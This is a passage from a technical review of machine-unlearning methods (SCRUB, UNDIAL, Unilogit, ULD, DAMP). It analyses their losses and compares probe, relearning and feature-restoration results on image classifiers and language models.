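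$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_r}\big[a\,\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p)+c\,H(y,p)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{D_f}\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_o\,\|\,p)\big]$$

The constants $a$ and $c$ set the weights of the two retain terms. Minimising the whole sum at once made the loss oscillate, because the forget and retain terms interfere with each other. SCRUB therefore alternates between them:

1. Copy the teacher's weights into the student.
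2. Train for one pass through the forget set, raising the divergence from the teacher.
3. Train for one pass through the retain set, lowering the divergence and the ordinary loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a few times, then finish with extra passes through the retain set if needed.

A ResNet needed two passes through the forget set and three through the retain set to forget one CIFAR-10 class. Leaving out the retain passes damaged accuracy on the other classes. With too few forget passes, the network started to classify the forget images correctly again.

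This procedure is designed to cause as many errors on the forget set as possible, which suits a developer who wants to remove wrong labels. Kurmanji and colleagues swapped the labels of 50 training images in each of two classes, trained a ResNet on the result and then made it forget those 100 images. The original network confused the two classes on 92 test images on average. SCRUB reduced this to 20, close to the retrained model's 18, while gradient difference reduced it only to 69.

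When the goal is privacy, however, too many errors on the forget set can reveal which images the network was made to forget. The rewind variant, SCRUB+R, therefore saves a checkpoint after every pass. After training, it measures the final model's error on held-out images of the same kind as the forget set, such as other pictures of the same class, and returns to the checkpoint whose error on the forget set is closest. The network can classify the held-out images only by generalising, so its error on them is used to estimate how often a model retrained without the forget images would get them wrong.

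In one test, a ResNet had to forget 100 images from a single CIFAR-10 class. A membership attack, for which 50 per cent accuracy is chance, was right 65 per cent of the time on the original network and 78 per cent after SCRUB, so forgetting had made the images easier to identify. Rewinding lowered the figure to 59 per cent, compared with 54 per cent for the retrained model. Rewinding can't help when the error on the forget set is too low throughout, and it matches only an error rate, so the rest of the output may still differ from a retrained model's.

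### No push at the start

SCRUB's forget term pushes the logits by $p-p_o$, the current probabilities minus the original ones. This push is zero at the start, when the student is an exact copy of the original model. The same is true of squared distance and cosine similarity, since each of the three measures is at its minimum or maximum when the two models agree. Something else must therefore move the student before any of these terms can have an effect.

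In SCRUB the retain loss can't do this, because training begins with the forget set. Weight decay could, since it shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, and Kurmanji and colleagues use it throughout. Batch normalisation, which rescales activations using averages over a batch of images, could too. If the student uses the current batch's averages and the teacher uses stored ones, their outputs differ even with identical weights. Rounding errors may also be enough with Adam, an optimiser that enlarges very small gradients.

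The first disturbance can also determine the direction of training. In the World Health Organization question, suppose weight decay shrinks every logit by 1 per cent. The probability of 1948 falls from 0.900 to 0.897, and SCRUB's push becomes about (−0.0028, +0.0015, +0.0009, +0.0004), which lowers that probability further. But if a disturbance raises the probability to 0.91, the push on the logit for 1948 is +0.01, and training makes the model more certain of the right answer. Training can go in this direction because the divergence also grows without limit as the probabilities of the other three years approach zero.

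Forgetting is still the more likely outcome over a long run, because the push towards it can reach 0.90 in size, while the push towards certainty can reach only 0.10. On most training images, the original model is almost certain of the label, so $p_o$ is almost the same as the label. SCRUB's forget term is then nearly identical to gradient ascent, and both start slowly and have no bound.

### Different outputs, same information

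Adding the same constant to every logit changes no probabilities, but it does change the squared distance and cosine similarity between the new logits and the original ones. If the four founding-date logits each fall by 10, the squared distance from the original is 400 and the cosine similarity falls from 1 to −0.60, but the model still gives 1948 a probability of 0.90.

A network could easily learn such a shift by adding the same vector to every row of its last weight matrix $W$. A retain loss based on probabilities would not penalise the change. Subtracting each model's average logit from its outputs before comparing them would remove the effect of the shift. The KL divergence doesn't need this correction because it compares probabilities.

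None of the three measures rules out a model that merely swaps the labels of the classes it should forget. Suppose a classifier must forget cats and dogs, and it learns to call every cat a dog and every dog a cat. Its accuracy on both classes is zero and its outputs are very different from the original's, but anyone who swaps the two names back recovers the original classifier. Swapping two rows of $W$ and their constants in $b$ would produce this result without changing the features. Training might produce this swap, because the push mostly raises the second most likely class, which for a cat is often "dog".

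A code of this kind can score better than real uncertainty. Moving each of the four founding-date probabilities one place down the list, and the last to the top, gives (0.01, 0.90, 0.06, 0.03). This output's divergence from the original is 3.86, compared with 0.97 for an even split. Cosine similarity has the same problem. It reaches its minimum of −1 only when the new logits are a negative multiple of the original ones, which reverses the ranking of the answers and always makes the correct year the least likely.

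Large differences in output are therefore poor evidence of removal. *Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) compares features directly on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, and reports that some unlearned models remain closer to the original model than to the retrained one.

### How far is far enough?

Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 10 per cent of the TOFU authors and measured its divergence from the original model during training. Under gradient ascent, the divergence grew very rapidly, with or without a retain loss. Under NPO, it grew much more slowly and levelled off at a moderate value. The NPO models also wrote more fluent answers, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that a moderate, stable divergence is preferable and that maximising divergence, as Chen and Yang did in 2023, may be a mistake.

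They measured $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,p_o)$, which reverses the order used in SCRUB. In the founding-date example, this divergence is zero for the original model, which still gives the right answer, and 1.37 for a model that assigns equal probability to the four years. Its maximum, 4.61, occurs when the model always answers 1946, the year to which the original model assigned the lowest probability. If the aim is to make the four years equally likely, neither minimising nor maximising this divergence achieves it.

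The experiment compares methods with different losses, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence itself. It also doesn't show how large the divergence should be. A retrained model would differ greatly from the original on some questions and hardly at all on others, so no single divergence value is right for the whole forget set.

### Lowering one logit

Some methods start from the original model's output but specify exactly how it should change. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, do this for language models. For each token of a forget text, they take the original model's logits, subtract a constant $\gamma$ from the logit of that token and leave the others alone:

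$$p_{\text{target}}=\mathrm{softmax}(z_o-\gamma e_y)$$

Here $e_y$ is 1 for the token in the text and 0 for all others. The model then learns this fixed target by ordinary cross-entropy.

With $\gamma=3$, the target for the founding date is (0.31, 0.41, 0.21, 0.07), and the first push is (−0.59, +0.35, +0.18, +0.06). This push is not zero, so training starts without help, and it stops when the model reaches the target. Because the target sets the probability of every answer, it does not reward using a code or drifting further away.

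With $\gamma=10$, the target is about (0.00, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10), almost the same as the result of the first step of tilted reweighting. The second step depends on how similar the classes are, which Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny measures by the angle between the classes' weight vectors in the last layer.

Dong and colleagues tested UNDIAL on GPT-Neo 125M, a small language model, using passages it had memorised from its training data. In the table, extraction measures how much the model's continuations overlap with those passages. MAUVE measures how closely its text on other subjects resembles human writing, and higher values are better.

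| Method | Extraction | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.202 | 0.718 |
| Gradient ascent, moderate | 0.092 | 0.119 |
| NPO, moderate | 0.114 | 0.685 |
| NPO, strong | 0.038 | 0.026 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 3 | 0.111 | 0.674 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 10 | 0.019 | 0.450 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 30 | 0.013 | 0.437 |

At moderate strength UNDIAL and NPO perform about equally well, but at higher strength NPO's text collapses, whereas UNDIAL's gets worse gradually. Raising $\gamma$ from 10 to 30 changes little, probably because most of the tokens already have almost no probability in the target. Dong and colleagues call the text at these settings high-quality, which seems generous because its perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the text is, rose from 17 to about 65.

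A variant that trains only on nouns and names gave a better balance between forgetting and text quality. These tokens carry most of the facts, so the training need not change the model's grammar.

UNDIAL training was also stable on MUSE-News, the benchmark of BBC articles, at both learning rates and all four values of $\gamma$ that Dong and colleagues tried, though a larger $\gamma$ did more damage to retained knowledge. UNDIAL also kept most of the model's usefulness over a series of forgetting requests, while gradient ascent and NPO lost nearly all of it, even with a retain loss.

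A weakness of using a fixed $\gamma$ is that its effect varies greatly between tokens. It lowers a token's log-odds by $\gamma$, so when $\gamma$ is 3, a probability of 0.90 falls to 0.31, but a probability of 0.999 falls only to 0.98. A model that learned this target perfectly would therefore still reproduce the most firmly memorised passages.

### Setting the probability directly

Vasilev, Herold and colleagues (2025), in *Unilogit*, remove this dependence by choosing the token's new probability instead of the size of the subtraction. They set it to $1/K$, where $K$ is the size of the vocabulary, and keep the other logits. The required logit for the forgotten token $y$ is

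$$\tilde z_y=\ln\frac{\sum_{i\neq y}e^{z_i}}{K-1}$$

For the founding date the target is (0.25, 0.45, 0.225, 0.075). Only the correct year gets the uniform value, and the others keep their proportions. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, $1/K$ is about 0.00003, so in practice this target too gives the right answer almost no probability, which could reveal it, as with random wrong labels.

Unlike UNDIAL, Unilogit recalculates its target from the current model at every step. The argument is that a good method brings the model closer to the retrained one, so the current model's outputs are a better starting point for the target than the original model's. Unilogit minimises the KL divergence from the current output to the target. A second KL term preserves the original outputs on the retain set.

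This forget loss is closer to gradient ascent than it looks. The target always keeps the other tokens in their current proportions, so the loss depends only on the forgotten token's probability $p_y$. Differentiating it gives the gradient-ascent gradient for that token multiplied by

$$p_y\,\ln\frac{(K-1)\,p_y}{1-p_y}$$

This weight is zero when $p_y=1/K$ and negative below that, so Unilogit amounts to gradient ascent with a stopping point. The first push on the founding date is (−0.30, +0.18, +0.09, +0.03), three times the push from gradient ascent.

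Vasilev and colleagues compared the methods on MUSE-News with Llama-2-7B, using a retain loss for each. The recitation and question-answering scores measure overlap with the correct text. The membership score is zero for the retrained model, and a score further from zero means that a model reveals more about which articles were in the training data.

| Model | Reciting forgotten articles | Questions on forgotten articles | Questions on retained articles | Membership |
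|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.6 | 63.3 | 55.0 | −99.8 |
| Retrained | 20.3 | 33.9 | 52.3 | 0 |
| NPO | 40.7 | 59.4 | 50.6 | −93.8 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4 | 41.5 | 59.1 | 53.0 | −99.8 |
| UNDIAL, γ = 4, tenfold learning rate | 21.2 | 18.7 | 26.5 | −96.9 |
| Unilogit | 39.4 | 52.4 | 50.9 | −99.8 |

Unilogit has the best balance, but it closes only about a third of the gap to the retrained model on questions about the forgotten articles. The membership test still detects those articles almost as easily as before unlearning. The two UNDIAL rows qualify the claim that UNDIAL is robust. Training may converge at any learning rate, but the result ranges from too little forgetting to the loss of half the retained knowledge.

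Three ablations on the same benchmark support Unilogit's design. When Vasilev and colleagues built the targets from the original model, Unilogit still did better than UNDIAL, so choosing the probability directly helps. Building the targets from the current model improved results further. Reversing the order of the KL divergence made forgetting markedly worse at the same level of retained knowledge.

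The order of the two distributions in the divergence affects only the weight on each token. In the reversed order, the push on the forgotten token's logit is $1/K-p_y$, almost the same as under Klochkov's −ln(1 − p) loss. For a token with a probability of 0.999 and a vocabulary of 32,000, that push is about −1, compared with −0.017 in the order Unilogit uses. At a probability of 0.01, the push is −0.01 in the reversed order and −0.06 in Unilogit's. Unilogit therefore pushes less on firmly memorised tokens and more on half-forgotten ones, which seems to be the better schedule here.

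Vasilev and colleagues also measured how far each method's targets were from the retrained model's outputs on 100 forget passages. UNDIAL's targets were no closer than the original model's outputs, and they moved further away as $\gamma$ increased. This is a serious problem because UNDIAL trains the model to match these targets. A likely cause is that UNDIAL lowers the logit of every token in the passage, even though most tokens in a news article are ordinary words that the retrained model would also predict. Unilogit also treats every token alike, but its targets moved closer to the retrained model's outputs during training and ended closer than the original model's outputs were.

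The experiments on RWKU, the benchmark of famous people, used no retain set. Even at its highest learning rate, UNDIAL lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on the forgotten people only from 68.4 to about 57, as expected if its targets still favoured the right answers. Unilogit lowered this score to 20.4, but also lowered the score on related knowledge from 77.5 to 65.7. Plain gradient ascent lowered the two scores to 39.3 and 74.0, close to Unilogit's trade-off curve. This similarity is expected if gradient ascent stops in time, because both losses push each token's logits in the same direction.

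### Subtracting a model that knows the material

UNDIAL and Unilogit both have to choose a target output. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, avoid that choice by training a second model to do the opposite. Their method, ULD, is an earlier and simpler form of the logit subtraction that Cong and colleagues use, with one helper model instead of two. It trains a small assistant to know the forget material and nothing else, then subtracts the assistant's logits from the original model's:

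$$z=z_o-\alpha z_a$$

Here $z_a$ are the assistant's logits and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the subtraction. Suppose the assistant gives 1948 a logit of 8 and the other years 0. With $\alpha=0.75$, the logit for 1948 falls by 6 and the probabilities become (0.02, 0.59, 0.29, 0.10), the same as UNDIAL's target with $\gamma=6$. On a question about retained knowledge, the assistant should give every token the same logit, so that the subtraction leaves the probabilities unchanged.

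For Llama-2-7B, Ji and colleagues build the assistant from the first 8 of the model's 32 layers and its output layer. They freeze these layers and train only small adapters, with about 20 million weights. The assistant learns the forget texts by ordinary cross-entropy and learns a uniform output on the retain texts. Both losses have a lower bound, and the assistant doesn't need to preserve the original model's general knowledge.

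In the test of forgetting 10 per cent of the TOFU authors, ULD reached a forget quality of 0.52 with no loss of utility. NPO with a retain loss reached 0.29, and its utility fell from 0.62 to 0.53. ULD still did some damage that the utility score does not reflect, as its overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 98.2 to 85.9.

Much of the success comes from extra training data. The assistant is also trained on paraphrases of the forget texts, so that it recognises a fact in different wording, and on versions with false answers, for which it learns a uniform output. Without either, ULD's forget quality was about 10⁻⁷. Removing all the ordinary retain data lowered it only to 0.22 and barely affected utility. Adding the same extra data to the competing methods made them worse.

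Subtraction doesn't guarantee sensible answers about the forgotten subject. After ten passes of training to forget Isaac Newton, the model replied that he was a fictional character who had never existed. It still answered correctly about Aristotle and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whereas a model trained with gradient ascent for the same number of passes answered all three questions by repeating the word "Christmas".

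ULD suppresses knowledge by design, because it keeps using the original weights unchanged. A company that runs the system on its own servers can apply the subtraction to every answer, though it must then run a second model. Anyone who obtains the weights can leave out the subtraction. Dong and colleagues also warn that a helper model of this kind, if leaked, would expose exactly the material that the developer wanted the original model to forget.

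## What linear probes find in image classifiers after forgetting

Unlike ULD, most forgetting methods change weights throughout the network, so they could remove a forgotten class from the network's features as well as its output. This is easiest to check in image classifiers, because every image has a known class and researchers can retrain a small network for comparison.

### Same output, different features

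Gao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. They made each network forget one or more classes. Their methods included random labels, SalUn, SCRUB and NegGrad+, a form of gradient difference that caps the size of each gradient. They also tested UNSIR and SVD unlearning. UNSIR damages the network with noise designed to raise the loss on the forgotten class, then repairs it on retained images. SVD unlearning edits the weights directly to weaken directions specific to the forgotten class.

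The probe was a new last layer trained on the full training set, including the forgotten images with their true labels. A simpler test averages the features of each class and assigns each test image to the class with the nearest average. The table gives accuracies in per cent on test images of the forgotten CIFAR-10 class, averaged over ten experiments, each with a different class to forget.

| Model | Output | Linear probe | Nearest class mean |
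|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.0 |
| Retrained | 0.0 | 77.4 | 47.1 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 92.5 | 80.3 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 92.6 | 93.7 |
| UNSIR | 0.5 | 85.3 | 62.7 |
| SCRUB | 0.0 | 74.8 | 55.3 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.0 | 67.1 | 52.0 |
| SVD | 0.0 | 61.8 | 34.5 |

After forgetting with random labels or SalUn, a linear probe (a new last layer) recognises the forgotten class almost as well as the original network did, although all six methods look equally successful by output accuracy. Gao and colleagues also followed one network while it was trained on random labels to forget aeroplanes. Its output accuracy on aeroplanes fell to zero within the first few steps, but the probe's accuracy hardly changed throughout.

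### What a network that never saw the class scores

Every probe score in the table is above the 10 per cent expected from guessing, including the 77.4 per cent for the retrained model, which was never trained on the forgotten class. Features such as wings, wheels and fur, which separate the other nine classes, also help to recognise the tenth, and the probe has 5,000 labelled images of that class to learn from. The retrained model's score, rather than 10 per cent, is therefore the baseline for judging whether a network still holds information from its original training.

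Only random labels, SalUn and UNSIR leave clearly more information about a single CIFAR-10 class than a linear probe finds in a network that never saw the class. SCRUB is close to that baseline, though its score varied by about eight points from class to class. NegGrad+ and SVD fall below it, so their features reveal less about the class to the probe. Gao and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly suppress the output, which fits random labels and SalUn much better than it fits gradient difference.

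The probe's accuracy on the other nine classes supports the same conclusion. With the retrained model's features, the probe gets 90.5 per cent of those images right, compared with 94.7 per cent for the model's own output. The probe's accuracy is lower because it must also recognise the tenth class, whose features overlap with those of the other classes. After random labels, accuracy barely drops, from 92.9 per cent for the model's output to 92.7 per cent for the probe, which suggests that the forgotten class still has a region of its own.

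The excess is larger and more general when a network has to forget many classes. These are probe accuracies on the forgotten classes in the other experiments:

| Model | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0 | 75.0 | 75.9 | 60.8 | 66.1 |
| Retrained | 67.3 | 85.2 | 60.9 | 46.4 | 30.4 |
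| Random labels | 90.3 | 79.0 | 72.1 | 58.0 | 57.8 |
| SalUn | 89.6 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 56.5 |
| SCRUB | 78.2 | 72.4 | 66.9 | 56.0 | 56.9 |
| NegGrad+ | 73.9 | 67.2 | 62.3 | 58.0 | 54.7 |

All four methods score about 25 points above the baseline after forgetting 20 Tiny-ImageNet classes. Gao and colleagues chose these classes in consecutive blocks, and neighbouring classes in ImageNet's numbering tend to be related, so the retrained model may have had no similar classes to learn useful features from. The single-class results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are much less reliable because they cover only five classes with at most 100 test images each. On CIFAR-100, the retrained model even scores higher than the original.

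The baseline also depends on how the experimenter trains the probe. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes another experiment with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in which the retrained model scored only 45.1 per cent. Four unlearning methods that are not in the tables above scored between 70 and 83 per cent in that experiment, with almost no output accuracy. In *Graph Propagated Projection Unlearning* (2026), SalUn scores 16.4 per cent on aeroplanes and gradient ascent 26.5, whereas Gao and colleagues found 92.6 per cent for SalUn on the same dataset. Differences in how aggressively each group ran the unlearning, or in the probe itself, could explain this gap. A probe score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a retrained model under the same probe.

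Pretraining can make the retrained model useless as a baseline. Gao and colleagues repeated the experiment with vision transformers pretrained on ImageNet before training on CIFAR-10. They started the "retrained" model from the same ImageNet weights and left out three CIFAR-10 classes only in the final stage of training. It scored 97.4 per cent under the probe, compared with 98.2 for the original and 98.3 for random labels. ImageNet contains many animals and vehicles, so the retrained model had already seen much the same kinds of objects under other labels.

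### Should a retrained model count as having forgotten?

*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* (2026) measures a probe's success relative to the retrained model. *SCOPE* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a class counts as deleted only if no linear probe can tell the forgotten classes apart better than chance. *Forgotten but Recognizable* (2026) likewise treats a new probe's ability to recognise a dog from the retrained model's features as a flaw in retraining.

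The two standards suit different aims. Someone who wants their photographs removed from a training set has no grounds to object to features that the network would have learned without those photographs. A company that publishes a feature extractor, and doesn't want anyone to build a recogniser for a certain class on top of it, has good reason to require that probes for that class do no better than chance. Meeting that requirement lowers accuracy on the retained classes when they depend on the same features. For example, a network that loses its features for fur in order to forget dogs will also be worse at recognising cats.

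A probe trained on thousands of labelled images may also learn the class afresh. The attack in *Unlearning's Blind Spots* uses far fewer labels. It replaces the class's vector in the last layer with the features of a single forgotten image or the average features of a handful. This restored accuracy on the forgotten class after several unlearning methods and lowered accuracy on the retained classes by at most one percentage point. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few images mostly failed to restore it. The attack's results still need a baseline, because class means alone identify the unseen class 47 per cent of the time in Gao and colleagues' retrained CIFAR-10 model.

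Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, use no images at all. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw random feature vectors and classify them with the unlearned model's last layer.
2. Keep the most confident vectors for each retained class as examples of that class.
3. Relabel the least confident vectors as the forgotten class.
4. Train only the last layer on these vectors, then test it on real images.

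A small training step on the relabelled vectors provably tends to help if the average of those vectors points in roughly the same direction as the average of the real forgotten features. Several methods allowed substantial recovery on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, but only some allowed more than a matched retrained model did. A retrained model can gain from the procedure because images of an unfamiliar class also tend to fall where the network is unsure. Recovery beyond the retrained model's level is stronger evidence of leftover structure than a high probe score, since the procedure supplies no examples of the class.

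### Why changing the last layer is enough

The last layer turns the features $\phi(x)$ into logits $W\phi(x)+b$, where $W$ has one row $w_i$ for each class. Papyan, Han and Donoho found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) that the features and rows tend towards a regular arrangement late in training. The features of all training images in a class end up close to the class mean. Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and lie at equal angles to each other, and each row of $W$ points in the same direction as its class mean.

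If the class means $\mu_i$ have length 1 and there are $C$ classes, then, as *POUR* (2025) states,

$$\mu_i\cdot\mu_j=-\frac{1}{C-1}\qquad(i\neq j)$$

For ten classes the inner product is −1/9. Gao and colleagues start from this arrangement, hold the features fixed and ask what gradient difference with weight decay does to the last layer when it has to forget class $k$. Up to a positive scale factor, their solution is

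$$w_k=-(1-\gamma)\,\mu_k,\qquad w_i\propto\alpha\,\mu_i+\beta\,\mu_k\quad(i\neq k)$$

where $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ lie between 0 and 1. The forgotten class's vector turns round to point directly away from its own mean, and the other vectors lean towards that mean. The network then never predicts the forgotten class for its training images, although their features are exactly what they were.

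The proof finds a point where the gradient is zero and assumes that the forgotten images are split equally among all retained classes. With weak weight decay, the loss could fall further if they all went to one retained class, which is closer to what gradient ascent did in the founding-date example. The forgotten class's vector would still point away from its mean.

Gao and colleagues note that a similar argument holds for random labels. A last layer can also produce uniform outputs without any change in the features. To do this, remove from every row the part that lies along the forgotten mean:

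$$w_i'=w_i-(w_i\cdot\mu_k)\,\mu_k$$

Suppose there are ten classes, each row starts out equal to its class mean, and the constants $b$ are zero. The logits are then as follows:

| Image and logit | Original | Forgotten vector flipped | Forgotten mean removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten image, forgotten class | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Forgotten image, each retained class | −0.11 | −0.11 | 0 |
| Retained image, its own class | 1 | 1 | 0.99 |
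| Retained image, forgotten class | −0.11 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Retained image, each other class | −0.11 | −0.11 | −0.12 |

Removing the forgotten mean makes all ten logits zero for a forgotten image, so its output is exactly uniform. A retained image keeps a logit of 0.99 for its own class and at most 0 for any other. Trained networks have much larger logits, and if every logit is ten times as large, a retained image's own class keeps a probability above 0.999 in all three columns.

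At that scale, the flipped vector gives the forgotten class a probability of about 0.00002 on its own images and splits the rest evenly among the nine other classes. This output is almost exactly the average target of random wrong labels. It also differs greatly from the original output, which is what a dissimilarity objective rewards. Changing the last layer alone can therefore satisfy all four families of forget loss while hardly affecting the retained classes, and restoring the old last layer would undo the forgetting.

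### Training only the last layer

The calculation shows that a solution of this kind exists, but training could reach a different one. Gao and colleagues measured the angle between each class's vector and its class mean after unlearning a CIFAR-10 class. The retained classes' vectors stayed nearly aligned with their means, while the forgotten class's vector moved well away from its mean.

They then ran each method again with every layer frozen except the last. Accuracy on a forgotten CIFAR-10 class fell to 0.01 per cent or less for every method. All the methods with a forget step had slightly higher accuracy on the retained classes than when the whole network could change. With SCRUB, for example, it was 93.1 instead of 91.4 per cent. Even ordinary training on the retained images, with no forget loss, reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to zero, compared with 47.7 per cent when all the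 layers could change. Last-layer training was somewhat less effective with ten CIFAR-100 classes to forget. With SalUn, accuracy on the forgotten images was still 4.2 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent under full training.

This proves that output accuracy can be low without any change in the features, although training all the layers may still change them. If the features are frozen, a probe must score the same 94 per cent as on the original network, whichever method is used on the last layer. After NegGrad+ was applied to all the layers, the probe scored 67.1 per cent, so the features must have changed considerably.

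Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied the difference in a toy network that compresses 16 input features into four numbers and reconstructs them. They trained it to stop reconstructing one feature, which shared a direction inside the network with another. With the compressing layer frozen, restoring a single constant in the output raised the network's AUROC for detecting the feature from 0.504 to 0.820. When that layer trained at the same rate as the rest, restoring the constant gave 0.501, no better than chance. The score of a linear probe on the four numbers fell from 0.867 to 0.511.

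Training on outputs can remove the linear trace of a feature, at least in a network with limited capacity. Samanta and colleagues found that training only the other outputs weakened the target feature, because the target interfered with them. However, predictors more flexible than linear probes could still detect it.

### Tying the last layer to the class means

As a remedy, Gao and colleagues propose resetting and freezing the last layer before each pass through the data. They compute the mean features of every class, subtract the overall mean, scale the results to length 1 and use them as the layer's weights. They then apply the usual forget and retain losses to the layers below. The forgotten class's weight vector can no longer turn away from that class's mean, so the loss can fall only if the features change.

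They say that this consistently brings probe accuracy significantly below the retrained model's. Their own results contradict this. These are the accuracies for one forgotten CIFAR-10 class, where the retrained model's probe score is 77.4 per cent:

| Method | Probe, ordinary last layer | Probe, class means | Output, class means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 92.5 | 85.7 | 80.7 |
| SalUn | 92.6 | 84.7 | 78.1 |
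| NegGrad+ | 67.1 | 68.0 | 54.5 |
| SCRUB | 74.8 | 60.7 | 33.8 |
| UNSIR | 85.3 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

Random labels and SalUn stay above the baseline, and NegGrad+ does slightly worse with the remedy than without it. Across the five methods and six combinations of dataset and forget set, the probe score is below the retrained model's in 19 of 30 cases. On Tiny-ImageNet with 20 classes to forget, only UNSIR scores below the retrained model.

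More seriously, the output column shows that with random labels and the remedy, the network still classifies four fifths of the forgotten images correctly, so it has barely forgotten them by any measure. UNSIR is the convincing case because its probe score is far below the baseline in all six settings and its accuracy on the nine retained CIFAR-10 classes is still 91.8 per cent. Once the last layer can't absorb the change, the same losses and similarly short training often fail to produce forgetting at all, which suggests that much of the earlier forgetting came from changes in the last layer.

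### Comparing whole sets of features

A probe tests one class at a time, whereas *Are We Truly Forgetting?* compares the overall arrangement of features in networks trained on ImageNet-1K. It uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similar the features of each pair of images are in one network, does the same for another network and compares the two patterns. A value of 100 means they match. The study also tests how useful the features are for other tasks by classifying an image from the five most similar ones in a labelled collection.

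In the main experiment, a ResNet-50 was trained to forget 100 of the 1,000 classes. The first two columns of the table below give accuracy on training images, and the last two give accuracy on photographs of 200 bird species from a separate dataset.

| Model | Forgotten classes | Retained classes | CKA with the retrained model | Accuracy on bird species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.2 | 80.1 | 82.1 | 43.4 |
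| Retrained | 0.0 | 76.0 | 100.0 | 36.9 |
| Largest wrong logit | 1.0 | 79.5 | 84.7 | 43.3 |
| SCRUB | 1.1 | 67.3 | 63.8 | 42.2 |
| Random labels | 6.3 | 14.3 | 5.8 | 8.0 |
| SalUn | 10.4 | 19.7 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 1.5 | 11.4 | 9.8 | 10.4 |

Labelling each forgotten image with the most likely retained class, as CovarNav does, gives an almost perfect output score but hardly changes the features. The last three methods, which trained on the forget set alone, badly damaged the features for every class. A probe on such a network would score low on retained classes as well as forgotten ones. This damage may explain some of the low probe scores that other researchers report for SalUn.

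All the unlearned networks stayed closer to the original than to the retrained model. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network trained briefly from the original will naturally stay near it, and two networks that start from different random weights would not match perfectly even with identical training data. The original and retrained models are also close to each other, because both learn much the same features from the other 900 classes.

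The study made the test harder by choosing classes to forget that resemble the bird species or household objects in the comparison dataset, so that retraining would change the relevant features more. As the number of these classes rose from 100 to 300, the best methods' output score stayed high, but their features became less like the retrained model's. Gao and colleagues found a similar result on Tiny-ImageNet, where the gap between outputs and features was also largest after related classes were removed together.

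### Restoring features by hand

Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, look for features of the forgotten class in the network's middle layers and try to reactivate them. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, they picked the 20 features that best indicated a bird. Deleting these from the original model lowered its accuracy on birds by at least 95 percentage points and left the other classes almost unaffected.

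They then ran each forgotten image through both the original and the unlearned model. For each bird feature, with value $o$ in the original and $u$ in the unlearned model, they substituted

$$u+a\,(o-u)$$

and let the remaining layers of the unlearned model finish the calculation. With $a=1$ this would copy the original value, but they used $a=10$. They tested 12 methods, counting retraining as one of them. Accuracies on birds, in per cent, included these:

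| Method | Before | Restored at layer 8 | Restored at layer 9 | Restored at layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.0 | 95.7 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| Random labels | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SCRUB | 6.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SalUn | 0.0 | 63.3 | 72.8 | 96.3 |
| EU-K | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Jang and colleagues conclude that most methods only suppress a class, but that EU-K, which resets and retrains some layers, deletes it. They attribute the retrained model's result to its starting point, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which they did not reset.

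The experiment doesn't fully support this conclusion. Because the restored values come from the original model, it shows that the unlearned model's later layers can still turn a strong bird signal into the answer "bird", but not that its earlier layers still produce that signal. The tenfold amplification is another reason for doubt. ImageNet pretraining may explain why the retrained model has bird features, but the model's CIFAR-10 output for "bird" was presumably never trained on bird images. It may still answer "bird" because the amplified activations are so unlike those of the nine retained classes that they lower all nine logits, leaving "bird" the highest.

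EU-K's zero is also ambiguous. If the later layers were retrained from random weights without any bird images, they may not use a bird signal even if the earlier layers still carry it clearly. Checking this would require a probe on the earlier layers.

Samanta and colleagues show why such experiments also need inputs that lack the feature. In their toy network, one simple edit reactivated the silenced output, but the output responded more strongly when the feature was absent than when it was present. The scores in Jang and colleagues' comparison cover only images of the forgotten class, so they can't rule out this kind of false recovery.

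### Removing a class at every depth

Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Class Unlearning via Depth-Aware Removal of Forget-Specific Directions*, point to another way the last layer can hide a class. Besides its vector, each class has a constant in $b$ that raises or lowers its logit for every image. Several methods they tested made the forgotten class's constant strongly negative, and lowering that constant by hand was enough to reduce accuracy on the class. A negative constant doesn't prove suppression, because retrained networks also learn to lower the logit of a class that never occurs in training.

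Their own method, DAMP, edits the weights without using a forget loss. At each of five depths it computes the mean activation of every class, and takes the part of the forgotten mean that no combination of retained means can reproduce. Scaled to length 1, this gives a direction $q$. The method then changes the next layer's weights so that they respond less to it:

$$W'=W\,(I-\alpha\,qq^\top)$$

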